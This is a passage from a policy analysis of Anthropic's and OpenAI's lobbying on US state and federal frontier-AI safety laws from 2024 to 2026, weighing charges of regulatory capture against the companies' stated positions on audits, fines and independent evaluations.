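The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. On the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Fortune. Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture. He later warned that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", like the state motor vehicle offices known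 for their queues, and that models would wait for approval while China went ahead.

In his post, Amodei argued that society does not have to choose between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He said that fair institutions can spread power, as courts do when they protect weak people better than mob justice would. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, such as more rigorous government tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.

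The economics behind this argument are sound. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that a frontier model earns its profits in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Suppose the closest competitor is thirteen weeks behind the leader. If testing delays the leader alone by eight weeks, the leader has the market to itself for five weeks instead of thirteen. Under such a rule, Anthropic would give up money to its competitors.

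But the rule would help challengers only if it exempted the follower when it reaches the same capability thirteen weeks later. If the follower's model must pass the same eight-week test, the leader's lead returns to thirteen weeks. The rule would therefore have to test only the best models at any given time, rather than every model with a dangerous capability.

The safety argument is for testing the later model at least as strictly as the first. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon in January, a model with the same ability is no less dangerous in April, and it is more dangerous if anyone can download it. Amodei could answer that a lighter test is enough for the second model because testers have learned from the first and defenders have had three months to prepare. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, where companies can fix the weaknesses that a new model finds. It is less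 convincing for biological weapons, because nobody can immunise a population in three months against whatever the model might help create.

Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he also supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. At that point the same test would affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer whose model fails can add filters, monitor its users and try again. An open-weight developer can't rely on those safeguards, because users can remove them from their own copies. It would have to make the model itself incapable of the harm or keep the weights private. A neutral test could therefore stop an open release while allowing a closed one with the same abilities.

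This is the best version of the entry-barrier charge, and it could be true even if no one acted in bad faith. The unequal effect may be justified if open release is more dangerous. Amodei says he wants rules to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Whether the rules do that will depend on how strict the tests are and who runs them. For now, the charge applies to proposals, not to the laws Anthropic had helped with by the end of 2025.

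Sacks's comparison with the DMV also proves less than he intended. Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that regulation is not the main reason for concentration in the car industry. The analogy with frontier AI is loose because restaurants are cheap to open, but that difference suggests that the cost of computing limits competition far more than any rule California has written.

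### How much the laws demand

The dilution charge has more support. SB 53 largely requires the biggest developers to continue their existing practices. A company that already publishes system cards can satisfy the transparency requirement by including the required information in them. The committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. *In 10 years, all bets are off* reports that when Amodei proposed a similar federal standard in June 2025, he said it would codify existing practices at the major companies.

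The law adds new requirements, including incident reports, summaries of internal risks and an anonymous channel for staff, and it makes it a violation for companies to break some of their promises. These changes benefit the public, but a company with a working safety programme could comply without changing when or whether it releases a model.

The fines show how little pressure the state can apply. The table compares the maximum fine for a first violation under several laws and drafts, for a company with $500 million in revenue and for one with $65 billion, the revenue Anthropic was expected to reach. The SB 1047 figures assume the $140 million training run from the earlier example.

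| Law or draft | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0015% |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | $10 million | 2% | 0.015% |
| SB 1047, final text (only after harm or an imminent threat) | $14 million | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3%, or $1.95 billion |

At $65 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $1.25 billion a week. If delaying a release by a week cost the company even a thousandth of that, paying California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be cheaper than waiting. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would harm the company's reputation. But the fine alone would not deter a developer that was falling behind its competitors.

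A fixed fine also takes a 130 times larger share of revenue from the company with $500 million in revenue than from the one with $65 billion. The European formula avoids this by setting the maximum fine as a percentage of revenue. If California's legislators had wanted to protect smaller companies without being lenient toward the largest, they could have done the same.

A weak law does not show that Anthropic weakened it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is fairly good on SB 1047, because Anthropic asked in writing for less enforcement before harm occurs and largely got it. The case is incomplete on SB 53, because nobody has said who wanted the smaller fine or the removal of the audits.

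Later critics from the safety movement made the charge about federal law instead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, took a leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill as a sign that the company's business interests were outweighing its safety concerns.

### Indirect routes to an advantage

A law that costs little to comply with can still help an incumbent if it prepares the way for a more expensive one. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for a government power to block or reverse releases that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that this would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. A system of approvals is much closer to what Stigler described than anything in SB 53. Approval imposes a fixed cost and takes time, and an established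 company with revenue from older models can wait more easily than a new company with none.

Audits raise a milder form of the same concern. Anthropic broke with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Three evaluations a year would cost a smaller frontier company a larger share of its income. But the proposal covers only large developers, and if audits were a good way to hurt competitors, Google would have as much reason as Anthropic to want them. Audits would also give the public the outside check that SB 53 lacks. If supporting them counted as evidence of capture, a developer could not support any strong rule without being suspected of it.

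Anthropic may also gain from regulation through its reputation, because businesses that buy AI care about reliability and may trust a company known for caution. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that mandatory disclosure would create "a level playing field". That benefits Anthropic commercially, because it already paid for safety programmes while some rivals could save money by doing less. It also benefits the public if the programmes reduce risk. The companies that lose are large ones that would otherwise have disclosed less, so this is a poor example of a barrier to entry.

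The charge of fear-mongering depends on reputation too. Sacks thinks Anthropic profits from frightening people. Baker, by contrast, complained that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. Both could be right if the warnings hurt every AI company but hurt Anthropic least. No one has measured this. Amodei blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised.

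The personnel links are easier to document. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. On 21 January 2026, three weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of the company's board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic later announced that he had left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for its policy work and government relations. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, dates that appointment to 4 August.

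The report went beyond Anthropic's requests on outside assessment and against them on company size, so it does not read like a favour to a future employer, although the timing looks bad. Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar discussed a job with the company while he was advising the state. The stronger concern is that the next adviser may notice where Cuéllar went and write more cautiously about possible employers. A waiting period before members of such panels can join the companies they advise on would reduce that risk without requiring anyone to prove misconduct.

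Anthropic has also hired from government more directly. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei defended this against a charge of partisanship by saying that every major AI company employs people from both parties, and that former senior Trump officials sat on Anthropic's advisory council. But for someone worried about industry influence, hiring from both parties makes the problem larger.

### Positions that cost Anthropic something

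Anthropic's defenders often point to times it has acted against its own interests. In his statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, and that it gave up significant revenue as a result. The company also supports strict controls on chip exports, a position it repeated in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* while otherwise praising the administration. The table lists the main examples and how each might still have served the company.

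| Position | Cost to Anthropic | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers and supporting chip controls | Lost sales and disputes with the White House | Chip controls slow Chinese rivals that give models away |
| Offering to share liability under SB 1047 | Exposure to very large claims | A better chance of reducing enforcement before harm |
| Opposing the federal moratorium | Goodwill in the White House | A better reputation with staff, customers and safety groups |
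| Endorsing SB 53 | Legal duties and a break with trade groups | Large rivals must match its disclosures |
| Asking for a power to block releases | Possible delays to its own models | Rivals face the same delays, and open-weight developers may face worse |

Opposing the moratorium probably did Anthropic the most political harm, although the effect is hard to isolate. By August 2026, the company was on a Pentagon blacklist and fighting the government over exports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. But it had quarrelled with the administration about much more than state laws. Nolan notes that Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

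These drawbacks are evidence against the crudest version of the accusation, that Anthropic supports whatever raises its profits this year. They don't show whether Anthropic is sincere or following a long-term strategy, because every position in the table also has a plausible benefit for the company. Taking a position despite its drawbacks is good evidence of sincerity only if a merely strategic company would have refused to take it, and a strategic company with Anthropic's customers and staff might have taken all five.

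Employees' honesty would not settle the question, because managers decide which proposals to publish. A policy team can believe what it writes while the company quietly drops the ideas that would hurt it most. The result would look much like Anthropic's record of sincere arguments for rules the company can accept. Cases where a safety commitment conflicts with plans for the next model are better evidence, and when Anthropic faced that choice over its pledge to pause, it gave up the pledge.

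The capture charge therefore survives only as a claim of modest dilution. Anthropic used its influence in 2024 to reduce the state's power to act before harm, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which required little of the company and carried a trivial fine. The law still gave the public more than it had before, so this is at most what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. That is a reason to strengthen SB 53, not to repeal it, and Sacks's remedy of having no state rules would make the problem worse. The columnist Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, draws a more fitting conclusion. He thinks that Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the rules.

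## Stronger state laws and campaign spending, December 2025 to November 2026

California legislators added outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but the bill became law without them. Requiring them was therefore an obvious way for the next states to go further. New York tried to do so but gave up, Illinois succeeded, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter measure than Illinois's.

### New York drops its audits

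New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, and by then its text was closer to California's. The original bill required outside audits, which CSIS says met fierce opposition. The signed version only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside assessors, as SB 53 does. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, but includes no whistleblower protections.

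*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the audits were dropped after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". OpenAI's part in those negotiations is the best documented. It pressed Hochul to align the bill with California's law instead of exceeding it, according to Terms.Law (2026). Bordelon's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into both states' laws, and that the laws largely reflect the company's preferences.

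The request was specific and the change matched it, which is decent evidence of influence. But Hochul was also hearing from opponents who wanted much more. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress, and that the California and New York proposals risked burdening companies in other states for little local benefit. President Trump also issued his order against "onerous" state AI laws in the month she signed. Under that pressure, Hochul could defend a near-copy of California's law more easily than a stricter one of her own.

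OpenAI was also pushing legislators in a direction they had already taken. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the three most significant frontier bills shared a core of transparency rules, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Anthropic supported the New York law too, according to WIRED, but its support doesn't show that it tried to keep the audits.

### A shield against liability in Illinois

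In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic started on opposite sides. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026 (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). The bill protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. The protection applied even if a model had materially helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. In return, developers had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no way to enforce it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

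Suppose a developer skips a biological test that all its competitors run, and a terrorist then uses its model to make a toxin. If 60 people died, their families could sue for negligence and argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test. If 200 people died, SB 3444 would have given the company more protection by requiring the families to prove recklessness or intent, which is much harder.

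OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, so the bill set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called trading a weak duty for near-total protection "pretty indefensible".

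Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. The bill's findings, published by the Illinois General Assembly, include a warning that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Legislators could later cite that passage to regulate companies that are now exempt, which could raise barriers to entry.

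This disagreement reflects well on Anthropic, because the shield would have protected it as much as OpenAI. But experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic probably gave up little by opposing it. Defeating the shield would also only preserve existing negligence law. The new liability in SB 3261 covered harm to children and did not include the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered to share in 2024.

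### Copying laws or raising the bar

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls his plan for the states "reverse federalism". He told Bordelon that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI wants several large states to "mirror each other" until their laws amount to a national standard. He assumed that Democratic states would regulate anyway, and that OpenAI could affect only what kind of rules they chose. His model is data privacy, where technology lobbyists persuaded many states to pass near-identical laws after Congress failed to act. Privacy advocates widely regard those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people can't sue under them. Lehane says OpenAI is asking for relatively strong rules, which he hopes will reduce public hostility to AI.

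Anthropic wants each new law to be stricter than the last. In July 2026, Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most powerful systems. Fernandez attributed the change since SB 53 to rapid advances in AI capabilities. That reason is fair, but Dario Amodei had already made the same point to Governor Newsom in 2024.

The two plans overlap because a developer can use one safety framework for the whole country. If Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor, people in Ohio also benefit. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market. Under either plan, a few states would set the rules for everyone. OpenAI's plan would make the national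 standard whichever law most of those states have copied, while Anthropic's would make it the strictest law that any large state passes.

Anthropic thinks the federal government, not the states, should have the power to block dangerous models, though Fernandez called the question "an evolving conversation". WIRED found no comparable campaign by frontier laboratories on issues voters raise more often, such as jobs, data centres and chatbots' effects on children. Developers can influence which AI risks legislators spend time on even if they never change the text of a bill.

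### Illinois adds the audit

Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, and the House approved it unanimously within days. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July with Anthropic representatives present.

SB 315 follows SB 53 in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers must report within 72 hours, as in New York, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life. The law adds an annual audit by an independent third party, who checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. The duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins'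 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date, but the audits begin a year later.

The companies' joint support could mean that outside audits had become an accepted norm, or that this kind of audit places little burden on them. There is good evidence that the burden is small. The audit happens once a year and is not a condition of releasing a model, so it need not delay a product, whereas the auditor's certificate in the early SB 1047 could have. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the two endorsements as a sign that frontier companies do not expect compliance to be burdensome.

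The auditor also doesn't judge whether the framework is adequate. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, gave Dougherty the example of a company that promises to do A, B, C and D. The company does all four and the auditor confirms it, but the model is still too risky to release. Such audits may give companies another reason to promise less, because an auditor can't find a breach of a commitment that isn't in the framework.

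Other parts of the industry opposed the audit requirement. The trade association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, also opposed the bill. Opponents had defeated the same requirement in California and New York, so they evidently considered it important.

SB 315 set a worthwhile norm that was easy for developers to accept. An auditor could settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it would see the internal evidence that outsiders lacked. The agreement also gave safety groups a minimum to insist on in negotiations over a federal law. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept an outside judgement on whether its models are safe, which Massachusetts soon asked the company to do.

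### Massachusetts and independent evaluation

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold was trying to regulate frontier models before Anthropic endorsed any state's law. He filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) on 17 January 2025. The Massachusetts Legislature says the bill includes a "killswitch" for the highest-risk models, much like the shutdown duty in SB 1047.

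In July 2026, senators put a new set of AI rules into a $575 million economic development bill. The Ways and Means committee approved the package by 16 to 0 on 16 July, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The full Senate passed it just after midnight on 24 July, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports. The strictest AI provisions came from an amendment during the debate, which the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) sets out in full. They would create three checks on large developers:

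1. **Risk report.** At least every 180 days, the developer publishes an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. This includes any internal model that is materially more capable than those it has released. The report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.
2. **Compliance audit.** Once a year, a third party checks whether the developer has followed most of the law's other requirements, as in Illinois.
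3. **Independent evaluation.** At least every 120 days, outside experts make their own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk. They can examine the company's most capable models and its unredacted documents, and put questions to its staff.

The evaluators must also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and say whether they disagree with anything in the developer's risk report. They then publish their findings. This would address Wisor's complaint about SB 315, because the outside evaluators would judge the danger itself rather than whether the company followed its own plan. However, the state could not use the findings to stop AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

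If the law covered the same five Bay Area companies as SB 53, outsiders would have to complete at least 15 evaluations and five audits a year, in a field already short of qualified people.

The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. The amendment forbids them to depend financially on a developer, but lets the developer pay them market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. A small non-profit that earned most of its income from one company's three yearly evaluations would be hard to call independent. The drafters apparently saw this problem, since they told the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators and, if legislators provide the money, to arrange public or pooled funding. Until that funding exists, developers would choose and pay their own evaluators.

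Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In letters to legislators in August, OpenAI warned against "fragmented oversight" and recommended an audit requirement like Illinois's instead. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

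OpenAI also argued that the evaluations would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks. The amendment doesn't support this well, because it sets a schedule for evaluations but doesn't require developers to wait for one before releasing a model. OpenAI may be right that the evaluations would take up the time of staff preparing releases. A critical public report would also make a release harder to defend, though that is much of the reason for publishing one.

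The proposal would require less change from Anthropic than from some competitors, because Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 already included a commitment to publish regular risk reports. As with SB 53, Anthropic was asking the state to make rivals do something it had chosen to do itself. The independent evaluations go further, because Anthropic would have to let outsiders evaluate its most capable models every four months and publish their disagreements, rather than inviting them when it chose. This is the most demanding state rule that Anthropic has supported, and the dilution charge does not apply to it.

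The rule still needs the agreement of the House, which passed its own version of the economic bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July with no frontier AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey had not proposed any either. Six negotiators, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. They had not agreed by 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), and the bill will expire unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027. The delay is not good evidence of resistance to the AI rules, because the package also covers housing, e-bikes and happy hours, and the legislature had a dozen bills in similar talks.

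### What the campaign money can show

AI companies and their executives also funded election campaigns while they lobbied over these bills. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up its own groups, including one in California, to spend on state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

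Calling Leading the Future OpenAI's group is a little too simple, because the money came from Brockman personally. But the separation is not complete, since Lehane said he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way", according to Transformer. Anthropic's $20 million was the company's own money, so Anthropic's responsibility for the spending is easier to establish.

In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Public First Action's side defended him, which made his race the most direct contest between the two camps. Attacking a sponsor shows other legislators that they might be attacked for a similar bill, which could deter them whether or not Bores won. The attack apparently did little to deter legislators in Illinois. Six months later,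 while Leading the Future was still spending heavily, the state's House passed a stricter bill than New York's with no votes against.

Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, then expressed support for SB 315 only after it had passed. The American Innovators Network, which shares a backer with Build American AI, had opposed the bill. An endorsement made too late to stop or change the bill suggests that the super PAC's money did not give its donors control over state law. PYMNTS reports that legislators increasingly see fighting the AI industry as an electoral advantage, which may explain why the money had limited effect. An attack funded by AI investors may therefore help the candidate it targets.

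The number of victories in November 2026 is a poor measure of this money's effect. By late May, Leading the Future had spent almost $1 million supporting Ritchie Torres and hundreds of thousands of dollars supporting Rob Menendez. Both were sitting members of Congress, and a group that backs incumbents will usually have a good record whatever its advertisements achieve. A candidate's victory also does not show what the donors got from it. Showing that would require a vote or an amendment that changed after the money arrived.

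Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in Massachusetts (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). In August, they gave nearly $10,000 to House Speaker Ron Mariano and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House Ways and Means committee (NewBostonPost, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000*). Michlewitz had just become one of the six negotiators on the economic bill.

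The choice of recipients looks deliberate, since both men led the House, which had left out the AI rules. Massachusetts limits an individual's gifts to a candidate to $1,000 a year, so roughly ten or more employees must have given to Mariano. The August donations can't explain the Senate's strict text, which senators had already passed in July. They could only have influenced the House, which had still not accepted the rules by early December. The employees may have acted without the company's direction, but a legislator who receives ten donations from one company's staff will probably notice where they work.

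### Whether outside groups needed a developer

Advocacy groups worked on all these laws. The Secure AI Project backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In Massachusetts, it supports the evaluations and has written to the negotiators. Encode, one of SB 1047's original sponsors, also supports the evaluations. Neither group trains frontier models, so states don't need a developer to propose strict rules or explain them to legislators. The history of the outside audit, which all four states considered, can show what a developer's support adds.

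| State | Outside check under consideration | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Annual audit from 2030 | Endorsed the bill after legislators dropped the audit | No support before signature | Dropped |
| New York, RAISE Act | Independent audit | Supported the law | Asked for alignment with California | Dropped |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Supported | Supported | Enacted |
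| Massachusetts | Annual audit, and evaluations every 120 days | Supported | Opposed, preferring Illinois's audit | In negotiation |

Outside groups supported the bill in every state, but the only audit requirement enacted so far is the one that OpenAI also supported, which suggests that developers' positions mattered. The evidence for Anthropic's influence is weaker, since its support for the New York law did not keep the audit requirement in it. OpenAI's acceptance may have helped more in Illinois because legislators did not expect it. It also left the trade groups opposing a rule that two of the largest companies affected said they could accept.

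Four states are too few to prove this. Illinois also voted a few weeks after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and one of SB 315's sponsors alluded to that model when he defended the bill. Legislators may have become more willing to require audits because the danger seemed more real, and OpenAI may have adjusted to a law it expected to pass anyway. Lehane's remark that regulation was coming in any case fits this explanation. Massachusetts will be a better test of Anthropic's own influence, because Anthropic and the safety groups face both OpenAI and Google there.

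OpenAI took the outside groups seriously enough to subpoena Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in 2025 over his work on SB 53, according to Bordelon. The groups have since become better funded and can now keep a lasting presence in state capitals. But PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that some of those pressing for tougher rules receive support connected to Anthropic, though it does not name them. If Anthropic's money helps pay for a group's lobbying, a law the group wins is weaker evidence of what outsiders can achieve without a frontier developer.

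## Anthropic's federal proposal and its leaked draft bill, June to December 2026

Congress can override state laws on frontier models. In June 2026, members of the House published draft legislation that would do so but, unlike the 2025 moratorium, offered substantial federal rules in exchange. Anthropic released its own federal proposal the same month. By autumn it was also circulating a confidential draft bill, which was weaker than the proposal it was supposed to put into legal language.

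### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They released it on 4 June as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

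Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws, as Bullock explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the bill. After months of dismissing AI's national security risks, the White House had also just called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release.

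The draft runs to 269 pages and covers subjects as distant from catastrophe as school curricula. Its rules for frontier developers have three main parts:

1. **Disclosure.** Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, much as they do under SB 53.
2. **Audits.** Independent organisations, licensed by the government, regularly assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate.
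3. **Rule-making.** The Commerce Department can set a minimum quality for the published documents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would receive $100 million a year and become a regulator, must write rules on auditors' licences, their conflicts of interest and what an audit has to include.

The audits go further than those in Illinois, where the auditor checks only whether a company has followed the law and its own plan. The power to set minimum standards would also fix a weakness in SB 53. Bullock points out that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its precautions, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department reject such a framework.

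The penalties would also be higher, at up to $1 million a day. A single breach lasting 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, however, $1 million a day is only about 0.6% of revenue.

In exchange, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The office also expected the draft to override California's rule on disclosing training data.

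Bullock thought trading three state safety laws for a strong federal one would be very reasonable, but doubted courts would read the clause so narrowly. He cited a Supreme Court case in which California, barred by federal law from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a state law that let companies sell a chatbot to children only if they had trained it to handle talk of suicide. The law would regulate sales on paper, but a company could comply only by changing how it developed the model.

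He was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks grew. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but expected it to do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

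Another gap Bullock identified was that a developer might not have to do anything if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

### What Anthropic proposed in June

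Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits its proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products on sale and so falls outside SB 53's revenue threshold. The framework addresses four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse.

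Developers would have to test their models for these risks, publish the results and regular risk reports, and have at least one qualified outside evaluator publish a review of that work. They would also have to protect their models against theft. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

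In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted AI regulation to work like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires testing before an aircraft can carry passengers. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could evaluate the models. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

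This was a large change from 2024, when Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement before harm occurred. Amodei explained that rules written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, whereas now "the risks are clearly here". His earlier position gives this explanation some credibility. In August 2024 he told Governor Newsom that prescriptive rules might start to make sense in two to three years, and he published the essay a little under two years later. If Anthropic had only wanted to delay regulation, it would probably have found a reason to wait longer.

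Anthropic also argued that Congress should preempt state safety laws only if the federal law was "at least as strong" as the framework, and should still leave states free to regulate everything else, such as child safety. These conditions provide a clear standard for judging the draft bill that followed.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5. In practice, Bullock writes, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely. The News International reports that the order affected two models and that the government lifted it on 30 June, after 18 days. Whether or not the danger justified the order, the department had used a power designed for other purposes and given the company no due process. Another sudden withdrawal could have been very expensive for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments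 to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting.

### The draft bill that Politico published

Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing the text to lawmakers, and a spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The table compares the draft with the framework to check that statement. Its description of the draft comes from The News International, Hashim, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

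| Subject | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may stop a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Dangers that can justify stopping it | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | The first three |
| Who decides | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
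| Outside evaluators | Qualified, with standards set by government and industry | Registered with the Commerce Department, but able to certify themselves |
| Changing the rules later | Start lightly and adapt as models advance | Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

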